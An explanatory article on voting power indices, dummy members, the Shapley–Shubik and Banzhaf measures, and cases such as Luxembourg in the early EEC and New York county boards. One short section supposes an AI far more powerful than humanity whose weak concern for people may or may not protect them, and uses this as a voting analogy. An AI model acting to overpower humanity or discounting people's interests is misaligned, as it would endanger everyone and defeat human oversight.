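# Voting power indices and when a member with a small weight has no influence

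## What is weighted voting, and how can a vote count for nothing?

In weighted voting, some members of a body cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own. In the Electoral College, which elects the US president, almost every state casts all its electoral votes for one candidate. The states' blocks ranged from 3 to 55 votes in the version that Miller analysed in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College* (2009). A party whose members of parliament always vote together is in effect one voter with as many votes as it has seats. The usual reason for such rules is that it seems fair for a larger population or a larger investment to count for more.

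However, a member with very few votes can have as much influence as one with many, and a member with a large block of votes can be unable to change any result. Political scientists, economists and mathematicians have developed measures of this influence, called power indices.

### Members, quotas and pivots

Most of the theory deals with the simplest kind of decision, in which everyone votes yes or no and a proposal passes or fails. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) sets out the usual framework. A *member* is anything that casts its votes as a block, whether a person, a state or a party, and its *weight* is the number of votes in the block. The *quota* is the total weight in favour that a proposal needs in order to pass. The standard shorthand lists the quota and then the weights, [q; w1, w2, ..., wn], so [51; 49, 49, 2] describes three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where a proposal needs 51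 votes to pass. A *coalition* is any set of members who vote yes, whether or not they agreed to vote together. It wins if its total weight reaches the quota and loses otherwise.

A member is *pivotal* in a vote if switching its own vote would change the result while all the other votes stayed the same. This depends on how the others vote, so a member may be pivotal in one vote and not in the next. A *dummy*, which Napel also calls a "null player", is never pivotal, however the others vote. A *dictator* decides every outcome alone, which makes every other member a dummy. A *veto member* can block any proposal but may need other members' support to pass one.

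Simple arithmetic is enough to identify a veto member or a dictator. A member has a veto if the combined weight of all the others is below the quota. It is a dictator if its own weight also reaches the quota. Dummies are harder to identify because finding them requires knowing which totals the other members' weights can form.

### Two small bodies

Two example bodies each have 100 votes and a quota of 51, a bare majority. In [51; 49, 49, 2], members A and B have 49 votes each and C has 2. In [51; 60, 39, 1], A has 60 votes, B has 39 and C has 1. Three members can vote for or against in eight combinations, and the table gives the total in favour and the result for each.

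| Members voting yes | [51; 49, 49, 2] | [51; 60, 39, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, fails | 0, fails |
| A | 49, fails | 60, passes |
| B | 49, fails | 39, fails |
| C | 2, fails | 1, fails |
| A and B | 98, passes | 99, passes |
| A and C | 51, passes | 61, passes |
| B and C | 51, passes | 40, fails |
| A, B and C | 100, passes | 100, passes |

In [51; 49, 49, 2], no member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. If A and B both vote no, the proposal fails whatever C does with its 2 votes. If both vote yes, it passes without C, with 98 votes. If they disagree, the total is 49 without C and 51 with it, so C decides. C is therefore pivotal in two of the four ways A and B can vote. A is also pivotal in two cases out of four, when exactly one of B and C votes yes. The member with 2 votes is thus in the same position as the members with 49. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *A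 Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, use these weights to describe a parliament of three parties, all equally critical to passing a bill.

In [51; 60, 39, 1], the result matches A's vote in every row of the table, so A is a dictator and B and C are dummies. B's 39 votes have no effect on the result, just like C's single vote. B would still have no effect if it took over C's vote.

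The two bodies look very different, but only a few votes separate them. In [51; 60, 39, 1], A can transfer up to nine votes to C and remain a dictator, because it still has the 51 votes needed to pass a proposal alone. If it transfers a tenth, giving [51; 50, 39, 11], A needs one ally to pass a proposal, but it has a veto because B and C have only 50 votes between them. B and C now have some influence, and they have the same amount even though B has more than three times as many votes as C. Each is pivotal in one case out of four, while A is pivotal in three. If A transfers one more vote, giving [51; 49, 39, 12], B and C can win without A, and all three members have equal influence, each pivotal in two cases out of four.

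Influence therefore depends on the list of winning coalitions, and quite different weights can produce the same list. Napel's example is a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Under simple majority, the member with 48% has more than triple the votes of the member with 15% but no more influence. One could write the same rule as [50; 49, 48, 2] or, most simply, as [2; 1, 1, 1].

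A rule that mentions no weights may also have a weighted form. In the UN Security Council, a proposal needs nine yes votes from the fifteen members, and each of the five permanent members can block it. Napel represents this with a quota of 39, a weight of 7 for each permanent member and a weight of 1 for each of the ten others. The permanent members have 35 votes together, so they need the support of four other members. If one permanent member votes no, the remaining fourteen members have only 38 votes, one too few. Napel acknowledges that this representation leaves out abstention. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that no pure yes-or-no model can capture the Council's rule, because a permanent member's abstention has a different effect from either a yes or a no. Some other rules have no weighted form. Napel's examples include US federal lawmaking, which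 involves the House, Senate, vice-president and president.

These definitions deliberately consider only the voting rule, not what the members want. Influence in this sense is called *a priori voting power*, and Napel warns that knowing it may help little in predicting any particular vote. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, gives the example of a Republican in a solidly Democratic state, who has little hope of affecting the result. That voter is weak because of other citizens' free choices, and would no longer be weak if enough of them changed their minds. A dummy, however, is weak because of the rule, and only a change in the weights or the quota can give its vote any influence. It can still argue, persuade and draft proposals.

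### Where the idea came from

People noticed that voting power can be out of proportion to votes before there was a theory of it. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, objected to giving states seats in the House of Representatives in exact proportion to population. He assumed that each state's delegates would vote as a block, and told the Maryland legislature that Virginia, with ten delegates to Delaware's one, would have more than ten times Delaware's power. Miller notes that Martin had also described the extreme case, in which a single member has a bare majority of the votes and therefore all the power.

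The principle was right, but the thirteen states were a poor example of it. Felsenthal and Machover find that if the states had voted as blocks, with 65 seats in total and a quota of 33, their power would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats. The delegates did not vote as blocks, and the argument disappeared from political debate.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the subject its first scientific treatment in 1946, when the new United Nations had raised hopes of something like a world government. Penrose assumed that all the other voters vote at random, and measured a voter's power by how far that voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. A dummy scores zero because it is on the winning side only by luck, about half the time. Felsenthal and Machover find that Penrose's name was almost absent from the mainstream literature on voting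 power until the late 1990s, by which time others had reinvented many of the same ideas.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik arrived at the question from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic interaction. Legislatures revise their rules over many years, and Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, point out that the mathematics of a revised rule can hide a bias in power that its designers neither intended nor suspected. They ask how to predict how well a proposed system would protect minority interests, and their index was a first step towards an answer. It counts pivots across the orders in which members might join a coalition, whereas Penrose had considered the ways they might vote.

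John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's approach in 1965 to address a legal question. The US Supreme Court had ruled on the size of electoral districts in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) and *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), and American lawyers were discussing the principle of "one person, one vote". Weighted voting looked like a convenient way to comply, because a county could keep its old towns as districts, however unequal, and give the representatives of the larger towns more votes. Banzhaf's article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, showed that such a scheme could leave some small towns with no power.

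New York's highest court considered two schemes of this kind in 1967. Washington County proposed to give its supervisors one vote for every 279 residents of their towns, and Saratoga County proposed one for every 600, with additional supervisors for the largest places. In Washington County, the three smallest towns would have had 2 votes each, and Kingsbury, the largest, would have had 39, in three blocks of 13. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Chief Judge Fuld adopted Banzhaf's standard, which measures a legislator's power by their ability to affect the result by voting, regardless of how many votes they have.

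Fuld's examples resemble the toy cases above. If one legislator represented 60% of the population and cast 60% of the votes, the plan would be invalid, because that legislator would have 100% of the power under simple majority rule. A plan would also be invalid if a legislator representing, for example, 5% of the population could never cast a decisive vote. Legislators with many votes might well have more influence over their colleagues, but the court did not consider that unconstitutional.

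Nobody could tell just by reading the two plans whether they met the standard. The court therefore required any county board that wanted weighted voting to justify it with a computer analysis. Neither board had done so, and the court struck down both plans. Banzhaf wrote the following year that the court had taken up some of the arguments in his amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case.

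Counties then searched for acceptable weights by trial and error. As the same court recounts in *Franklin v. Krause*, a computer analyst for Nassau County reviewed more than 2,000 combinations before the county's board settled on a plan with 130 votes in total. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the US Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting and insisted on districts of equal size, and American interest in measuring voting power declined.

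New York's counties still use the method. *Ontario County Weighted Voting*, by the research organisation CGR, describes a program that tried about a thousand sets of weights for the county's supervisors, using 2020 population figures. CGR recommended two sets, one for simple majorities and one for two-thirds majorities, because the same weights can give different power under a different quota. The state's association of counties, NYSAC (2022), still presents *Iannucci* as guidance. It warns in its slides that a town with more than half of a county's people could run the county alone under proportional weights.

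### Why the question comes up about AI

Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, so a system might keep some weak concern for people among its other aims. Some researchers think even a slight concern could be enough to protect people if the system became far more powerful than humanity, because sparing them would take a tiny fraction of its resources. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the premise, arguing that getting humanlike values partly into a machine is not the same as getting them in whole with a low "weighting". If an AI's values did vote on what it does, a weak concern for humans might be as effective as the member with 2 votes beside two members with 49 each, or as useless as the member with 1 vote beside a member with 60.

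## How do the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices measure influence?

Both indices measure influence by counting the cases in which a member is pivotal. They define a case differently, so they can give different values even for a body of three members. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A has 2 votes, B and C have 1 each, and a proposal needs 3 to pass. The winning coalitions are the same as in [51; 50, 39, 11], where A has a veto but needs B or C to pass anything.

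### Counting orders of support

The Shapley–Shubik index is based on the orders in which members could join the yes side one at a time. In each order, the member whose votes bring the total to the quota is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders (six for three members) in which it is pivotal.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
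| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The members' indices add up to 1 in any voting body, because every order has exactly one pivotal member.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, since ten members can join in more than 3.6 million of them. The general formula, as Napel gives it, groups together all the orders in which the same members come before member i:

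φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of members, S is a coalition that leaves out i, and s is the number of members in S. Σ means adding up the expression for every such S, including the empty one. The value v(S) is 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The second bracket is therefore 1 when adding i turns S from a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 by convention. The members of S can come before i in s! orders, the remaining members can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders, and all n members can be arranged in n! orders.

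In [3; 2, 1, 1], A turns three losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them: B alone, C alone, and B with C. The two single-member coalitions contribute 1!1!/3! = 1/6 each, and the pair contributes 2!0!/3! = 1/3, so A's Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3. B and C each turn a losing coalition into a winning one only by joining A alone, so each has an index of 1/6.

### Counting ways to vote

The Banzhaf measure ignores order and gives every way the others can vote the same weight:

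β′ᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The symbols are the same as before, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the other n − 1 members can vote. A is pivotal in three of the four ways B and C can vote, all except the one in which both vote no. B is pivotal only when A votes yes and C votes no. This gives absolute Banzhaf measures of 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

A member's β′ is the probability that its vote decides the result when every other member tosses a fair coin to decide how to vote. For A, it is 3/4. Penrose noticed that when all members vote this way, a member's chance of ending up on the winning side is (1 + β′)/2, which is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B or C.

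The three absolute values are probabilities, but they add up to 5/4 rather than 1 because one vote can have several pivotal members or none. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, the proposal passes, and either A or B could have stopped it. If all three vote no, nobody could have changed the result alone.

A member's Banzhaf index is its absolute measure divided by the sum of all members' absolute measures. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A has three pivotal positions and B and C have one each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same body as its worked example, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% and a quota of 60%.

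### How a share can mislead

Rescaling makes it easy to compare members of one body, but it discards how often each member is pivotal. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) compares three equal members under two rules. Under simple majority, each is pivotal half the time, as in [51; 49, 49, 2]. Under unanimity, a member is pivotal only when both the others vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. Each member's rescaled share is 1/3 under both rules, although each is pivotal twice as often under simple majority. The Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/3 in both cases.

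A member's share and its absolute measure can even move in opposite directions. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the fourth member has no votes and the other three must all agree. Each of those three has an absolute measure of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the fourth member receives a vote, giving [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first member is pivotal whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes. Its absolute measure rises to 3/8 while its share falls to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover, who give this example, found that users of the index commonly treated a larger share as more power, and admit having done so themselves.

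Mistaking a fall in Banzhaf share for a loss of absolute voting power has affected arguments about real institutions. In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean governments would vote as a bloc in the European Union's Council of Ministers, since their separate Banzhaf shares added up to about 0.32 and the bloc's share would be only 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that the bloc's absolute measure would be 0.355, more than the 0.325 sum of the four separate measures. The bloc's share would be smaller because other members would also be decisive more often, which is not obviously a reason for the four governments to vote separately.

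They also warn against relying on the sum of 0.325. Absolute measures are probabilities of events that can happen together, so adding them does not give a group's influence. For example, three equal members under simple majority each have a measure of 1/2, and their total of 3/2 is too large to be a probability.

If the quota keeps rising, every member with any votes eventually gains a veto. Herne and Nurmi (1993), in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council*, report that a member's Shapley–Shubik index reaches its maximum at the quota where it gains a veto, as one might expect, but its Banzhaf share may not, because the share also depends on how often the other members are pivotal. They recommend using the absolute measure instead, but it can also fail to reach its maximum there. When the three equal members change from majority to unanimity, each gains a veto but its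 absolute measure halves.

### Preventing and initiating action

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) measured a member's power to block proposals ("prevent action") separately from its power to get them passed ("initiate action"). The power to prevent action is the probability that the member is pivotal given that the proposal passes, and the power to initiate action is the probability that it is pivotal given that the proposal fails. Coleman also measured the power of the whole body to act, which is the probability that a proposal passes. As in Banzhaf's measure, each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote for or against.

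In [3; 2, 1, 1], three of the eight possible votes pass the proposal, so the body's power to act is 3/8. A could have stopped all three by voting no, and B could have stopped only the one in which A and B voted yes and C voted no. Of the five votes that fail, A could have reversed three by voting yes, and B could have reversed one. The table compares these values with those for three equal members.

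| Member | Absolute Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in [3; 2, 1, 1] | 3/4 | 1 | 3/5 |
| B or C in [3; 2, 1, 1] | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Any member in [2; 1, 1, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any member in [3; 1, 1, 1] | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 |

B in [3; 2, 1, 1] has the same absolute measure as a member of a unanimous committee. However, the committee member can block everything, and B can block a proposal only if C opposes it too. (In [3; 2, 1, 1], the powers to initiate happen to equal the Banzhaf shares, because the number of failing votes happens to equal the number of pivotal positions.)

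The absolute measure equals twice the body's power to act times the member's power to prevent. For A, this is 2 × 3/8 × 1 = 3/4. It also equals twice the chance that a proposal fails times the member's power to initiate, which for A is 2 × 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover consider Coleman's measures a useful refinement for bodies such as the Council of Ministers, where people may value the ability to block more than the ability to act, or the reverse. Other scholars largely overlooked this refinement because rescaling either of Coleman's measures so that the members' values add up to 1 gives the Banzhaf index.

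The body's power to act also measures how restrictive a rule is. Coleman found that the original structure of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it, and that enlargement further reduced its power to act. The original Council had eleven members and required seven yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. If every member votes yes or no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, or 2.8%. The figure for the present Council of fifteen is 2.6%.

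### Why the two indices give different numbers

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin derived both indices from assumptions about how likely members are to vote yes. Suppose each member votes yes with probability p. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, so A's probability of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)². B is pivotal if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Setting p to 1/2 gives the absolute Banzhaf measures, 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

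Straffin treated p as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If each member has its own p, independent of everyone else's, each member's chance of voting yes is 1/2 on average, and the results are again 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. If all the members share one p, their votes are no longer independent. Averaging the expressions over all values of p then gives the Shapley–Shubik values, which are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for A and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for B.

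Members agree more often when they share a probability p of voting yes that varies between proposals, because a high p makes them all likely to vote yes and a low p makes them all likely to vote no. B's vote decides the outcome only when A and C disagree in a particular way, and the chance of that falls from 1/4 with coin tosses to 1/6 with a shared p. In general, a shared p makes every number of yes votes equally likely, whereas coin tosses produce mostly close votes. Among four members, the chance that all vote the same way is 2/5 with a shared p and 1/8 with coin tosses.

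The two indices often differ only slightly in small bodies, as in Napel's example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. They rank the members in the same order in every weighted voting body.

| Weight | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index | Absolute Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45% | 44% | 11/16 |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 5/16 |
| 15 (each of three) | 11.7% | 12% | 3/16 |

The two indices can differ greatly when one large member faces many small ones. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, calculated both for shareholders in British companies. In Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% of the votes and the next largest had 3.5%. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28, while its Banzhaf index was at least 0.98. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as an independent coin toss, so the votes of thousands of small shareholders split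 almost evenly and a block of 22% nearly always decides the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index treats all shareholders as having the same unknown probability p of voting yes. The small shareholders' votes could then split in any proportion, and the large block matters only when p falls within a fairly narrow range.

The coin toss can also produce strange results when the quota is high. De Raaij and colleagues describe weights for Ontario County, New York, for decisions that need three quarters of the votes. The town of Victor has 14.1% of the population, but the best weights they found to match Banzhaf shares to population gave it 26.5% of the votes. That is enough for a veto, which the next largest town, with 12.6% of the population, does not get. If everyone tosses coins, the yes votes rarely come near three quarters, so a veto over the few proposals with that much support adds little to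 the measure. De Raaij and colleagues propose an "adaptive" version in which each member votes yes with a probability equal to the quota as a share of the total weight. For [3; 2, 1, 1] that share is 3/4, and the expressions above then give 15/16 for A and 3/16 for B.

### Influence over policy or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things, and don't just rest on different probabilities. The absolute Banzhaf measure concerns what they call I-power, a member's influence over what the body does. Here members vote on a proposal's merits, and the outcome affects all of them, however they voted. The Shapley–Shubik index concerns P-power, a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Here members want to be on the winning side and bargain over the terms for joining it.

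Suppose the winners in [3; 2, 1, 1] had £6 million to divide. The Shapley–Shubik values would estimate each member's expected share before the bargaining began as £4 million for A and £1 million each for B and C. On this interpretation, the values should add up to 1 because they are shares of a single prize, and a member's P-power is meaningful only as a share of the total.

Coleman objected that most votes do not give the winners a prize to share. A law or resolution has its own consequences, which its supporters cannot divide up as they please. One exception he allowed was a party convention, where the delegations that back the winning candidate may be rewarded with jobs. Felsenthal and Machover add that the prize model makes no sense under secret voting, because nobody could check who had kept to a bargain. Two less common indices also divide a winning coalition's value. Deegan and Packel's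 index counts only coalitions that need every member to win, and divides the value of each equally among its members. Johnston's index divides the value of each winning coalition equally among its pivotal members.

Scholars also dispute what justifies the Shapley–Shubik index. It is a special case of the Shapley value, a formula for what players in a game with binding agreements can expect to receive. People often defend it with a story in which members join in a random order and the pivotal member takes the whole prize. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Shapley and Shubik called the orders "just a convenient conceptual device", and argue that the index has no credible model of bargaining behind it. They also reject Straffin's derivation as a justification. It yields a measure of influence, but the shared p makes the members behave like clones of one another, an assumption that doesn't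 follow from the voting rule.

Napel is more sympathetic to the index. If members can change a proposal before they vote on it, the order of support has a natural meaning. The keenest members join first, and the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the proposal needs, so it can demand the most concessions. In a similar argument that involves no prize, the options lie along a line, such as the size of a budget, and each member's preferred point comes independently from the same distribution. All orders of the members along the line are then equally likely. Under simple majority, the pivotal member's preferred option is the one that no other can beat, so a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that the body adopts exactly what that member wants.

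This defence of the index seems better than the one based on a prize, because it covers ordinary policy decisions. It also suggests when to use each measure. If members vote on fixed proposals that someone else has written, the absolute Banzhaf measure gives the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome. If they negotiate the content themselves, the Shapley–Shubik index is easier to justify, provided that it is reasonable to treat all orders as equally likely.

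### What the axioms settle

Another way to choose an index is to list the properties that any sensible measure should have and see which measures satisfy them. Both the Shapley–Shubik index and the absolute Banzhaf measure satisfy three of the usual axioms:

- *Anonymity*: a member's value depends on its role under the rule and not on its name.
- *Null player*: a dummy has a value of zero.
- *Transfer*: take any two rules for the same members. Form a strict rule, under which a coalition wins only if it wins under both, and a lenient rule, under which it wins if it wins under either. A member's values under the two original rules must have the same sum as its values under the strict and lenient rules.

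A fourth axiom fixes the sum of the members' values. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the sum must be 1, a condition called efficiency. For the absolute Banzhaf measure, it must be the total number of pivotal positions divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Pradeep Dubey showed in 1975 that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies its four axioms, and Dubey and Shapley derived the Banzhaf measure from axioms in a similar way in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979).

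The body [3; 2, 1, 1] illustrates the fourth axiom, the transfer axiom. A coalition wins in this body if it contains A and B or if it contains A and C. This is the lenient combination of two rules, "A and B must agree" and "A and C must agree". The strict combination requires all three members to agree. By the transfer axiom, A's value in the body is its value under the first pair rule, plus its value under the second, minus its value under unanimity.

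When two members must agree and the third is a dummy, both measures give each of the two a value of 1/2. When all three must agree, the Shapley–Shubik values total 1, so each member gets 1/3, and the absolute Banzhaf values total 3/4, so each gets 1/4. A's Shapley–Shubik value is then 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and its absolute Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. B is a dummy under the second pair rule, so its values are 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4. The axioms give exactly the same values as the counts, and the two measures differ only because their totals differ.

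In 1954, Shapley and Shubik asserted that any scheme for measuring power in a committee must either give their index or lead to a contradiction. Felsenthal and Machover call this false, because the proof that Shapley and Shubik cited covers a much wider class of games and does not carry over to voting rules alone. Dubey's later proof is correct but needs the transfer axiom, which is hard to justify as a statement about power. In *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2001) tried to make the axioms more transparent by giving a clearer version of transfer and a weaker alternative to it.

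Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) argue in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* that nobody has yet given independent reasons for accepting a whole set of axioms that singles out one measure. They find the transfer axiom unmotivated, and the axioms that fix the members' total power either unnecessary or ad hoc. Felsenthal and Machover are less troubled by this for the absolute Banzhaf measure, because they think its probability model justifies it without any axioms. They think the Shapley–Shubik index is supported only by its axioms.

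Abizadeh and Vetta also question whether being pivotal is the right thing to count. If three members with equal votes all support a proposal under simple majority, none of them is pivotal, because the proposal would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no. But it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped to pass it. Their alternative gives each member partial credit based on the votes that would have resulted if one supporter had voted no. There are three such 2–1 votes, and each member is pivotal in two of them, so each gets a score of 2/3 for the unanimous vote.

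Researchers have not agreed on which index is better, so they often report both and leave readers to choose. Leech thinks this ambiguity has damaged the credibility of power indices as a whole, and his comparison of the two using British companies supported the Banzhaf index.

### Both indices give dummies zero

The two indices always agree on whether a member has any influence at all. Both sum over the coalitions that exclude member i, adding a positive amount for each one that i would turn from losing into winning, and they differ only in the size of those amounts. Both totals are therefore zero for a dummy, who turns no coalition into a winning one, and positive for any member who is pivotal at least once. Rescaling the Banzhaf measure doesn't change this, because dividing by a positive number leaves zero at zero and keeps positive totals positive.

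Coleman's two measures are also zero for dummies, members whose votes can never change the outcome, and only for dummies. So is any version in which all members vote yes independently with the same fixed probability, strictly between 0 and 1. Abizadeh and Vetta reject both classical indices but still require any measure of voting power to have this property. The indices can differ widely in how much influence they assign to a member with a few votes, but if one of them is zero for a member, they all are.

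## When is a small member a dummy, and how does the quota matter?

The quota, the member's weight and the totals that the other members can form are enough to identify a dummy without calculating an index.

Suppose a member has weight w and the others' yes votes add up to t. The proposal passes without the member's vote if t is at least the quota q, and with it if t is at least q − w. The member's vote therefore changes the result only when t is at least q − w and less than q. This range is the member's *pivot interval*. If the quota and all the weights are whole numbers, the interval contains w totals, from q − w to q − 1.

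A member is a dummy if and only if no combination of the other members has a total weight in that member's pivot interval. If some combination does, the member decides the result whenever exactly those others vote yes. In [51; 49, 49, 2], C's pivot interval consists of 49 and 50. A alone has 49 votes, so C is not a dummy. In [51; 60, 39, 1], B's interval runs from 12 to 50. The other two can form only 0, 1, 60 and 61, so B is a dummy despite its 39 votes.

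Equivalently, a member is a dummy if it belongs to no minimal winning coalition, meaning a winning coalition that would lose if any of its members left (Aziz, 2008, *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*). Aziz also notes that a member with more votes is always at least as influential as one with fewer. So if one member of a weighted body is a dummy, every member with the same weight or less is too.

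### Luxembourg in 1958

The best-known dummy is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. The EEC began with six member states in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

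Luxembourg's pivot interval contains a single total, 11. All the other states had an even number of votes, so their yes votes could add up to 10 or 12 but never to 11. At 10 the proposal failed even with Luxembourg's support, and at 12 it passed without it. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, and the other five states would have had the same influence if it had not been a member. Abizadeh and Vetta require that under any reasonable measure of voting power, adding a dummy to a body leaves everyone else's power unchanged.

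A quota of 11 would have made Luxembourg as powerful as Belgium, which had twice its votes. Luxembourg would have decided the outcome whenever the other states in favor had exactly 10 votes, as two large states and one of the 2-vote states did. Belgium's extra vote would have made no difference, because it would have mattered only if the three large states and the Netherlands could produce a total of 9, and they could produce only even totals.

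The textbook account leaves out some of the Council's voting rules. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that the plain 12-vote rule applied only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes needed 12 votes and the support of at least four of the six states. If France, Germany and Italy voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, the proposal had 12 votes but only three states, so Luxembourg's vote decided whether it passed. Some decisions, such as amending a Commission proposal, needed unanimity. The table gives the number of times each state is pivotal in the 32 ways the other five can vote.

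| Rule | France, Germany or Italy | Belgium or the Netherlands | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 votes and four states | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 votes (hypothetical) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Every state also had a veto during a transition period, until the end of 1965. In January 1966 the six reached a compromise that gave each an informal veto where its vital national interests were at stake. Luxembourg was thus a dummy under one procedure, but for much of the period it could block decisions in some other way.

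Mayer goes further and concludes that Luxembourg was not a dummy once the wider setting is taken into account. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were close partners who formed their own economic union, the Benelux Union. If they had decided each question by majority among themselves and then cast their 5 votes together, a proposal would have passed with the support of all three large states, or of two large states and two Benelux states. Those are exactly the winning coalitions under a quota of 11, so such a pact would have helped Luxembourg as much as lowering the quota to 11.

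Mayer's other arguments concern influence without a pivotal vote. In some bargaining models, members are chosen at random to make proposals, and even a dummy can gain something when it is chosen. Mayer also calculates an index based on which members can talk to each other, and it gives Luxembourg about 10% of the total. However, when everyone can talk to everyone, that index is positive for any dummy in a body without a dictator, so it can't show that Luxembourg's vote mattered. The four-state requirement is stronger evidence because it was part of the voting rule.

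In 1973 the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined, and the Council changed its weights. Luxembourg now had 2 votes out of 58, and its share fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The quota was 41, so Luxembourg was pivotal when the other members' yes votes totalled 39 or 40. The four largest states, with 10 votes each, could reach 40 by themselves. Luxembourg was pivotal in 5 of the 256 ways the other eight could vote, which is very few but more than before under the plain weighted rule.

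### Dummies with more votes

Luxembourg had no influence because its colleagues' totals were all even, but other sets of weights can also leave gaps in the possible totals. One of Banzhaf's examples was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. A Macmillan textbook gives its weights in 1958 as 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1, with a quota of 16 out of 30.

The supervisor with 3 votes had a pivot interval of 13 to 15. The other members' votes could total 11, from a 9 and the two 1s, or 16, from a 9 and the 7, but nothing in between. The supervisor with 3 votes was therefore a dummy despite holding a tenth of the votes, and so were the two with 1 vote each. Merging the three into one member with 5 votes wouldn't have helped, because any two of the large members could pass a proposal on their own, and one large member plus the 5 votes made at most 14. The supervisor with 7 votes was exactly as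 powerful as those with 9.

A dummy can be much larger than this even when there is no dictator. In [51; 26, 26, 26, 22], the fourth member has 22% of the votes and its pivot interval runs from 29 to 50. The other three can form only totals of 0, 26, 52 and 78, all outside that interval, so the fourth member is a dummy. Each of the other members has only four more votes but a third of the influence.

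The gaps in the other members' possible vote totals need not follow an obvious pattern. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* describes an imaginary county with the rule [10; 7, 4, 3, 3, 1]. The last member can change the outcome only when the others in a coalition have exactly 9 votes. Their weights include both odd and even numbers, but no combination adds up to 9. The last member is therefore in none of the minimal winning coalitions, which are the first member with any one of the next three, and those three together.

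Adding members does not necessarily stop a small member from being a dummy. De Raaij and colleagues consider a body in which one member has 1 vote, everyone else has 2, and a simple majority decides. If there are 100 members with 2 votes, the total is 201 and the quota is 101, so the small member decides whenever exactly 50 of them vote yes. It has the same influence as each of them. If one more member with 2 votes joins, the quota becomes 102. The small member would then decide only if the others cast exactly 101 yes votes, but their total is always even, so it is a dummy.

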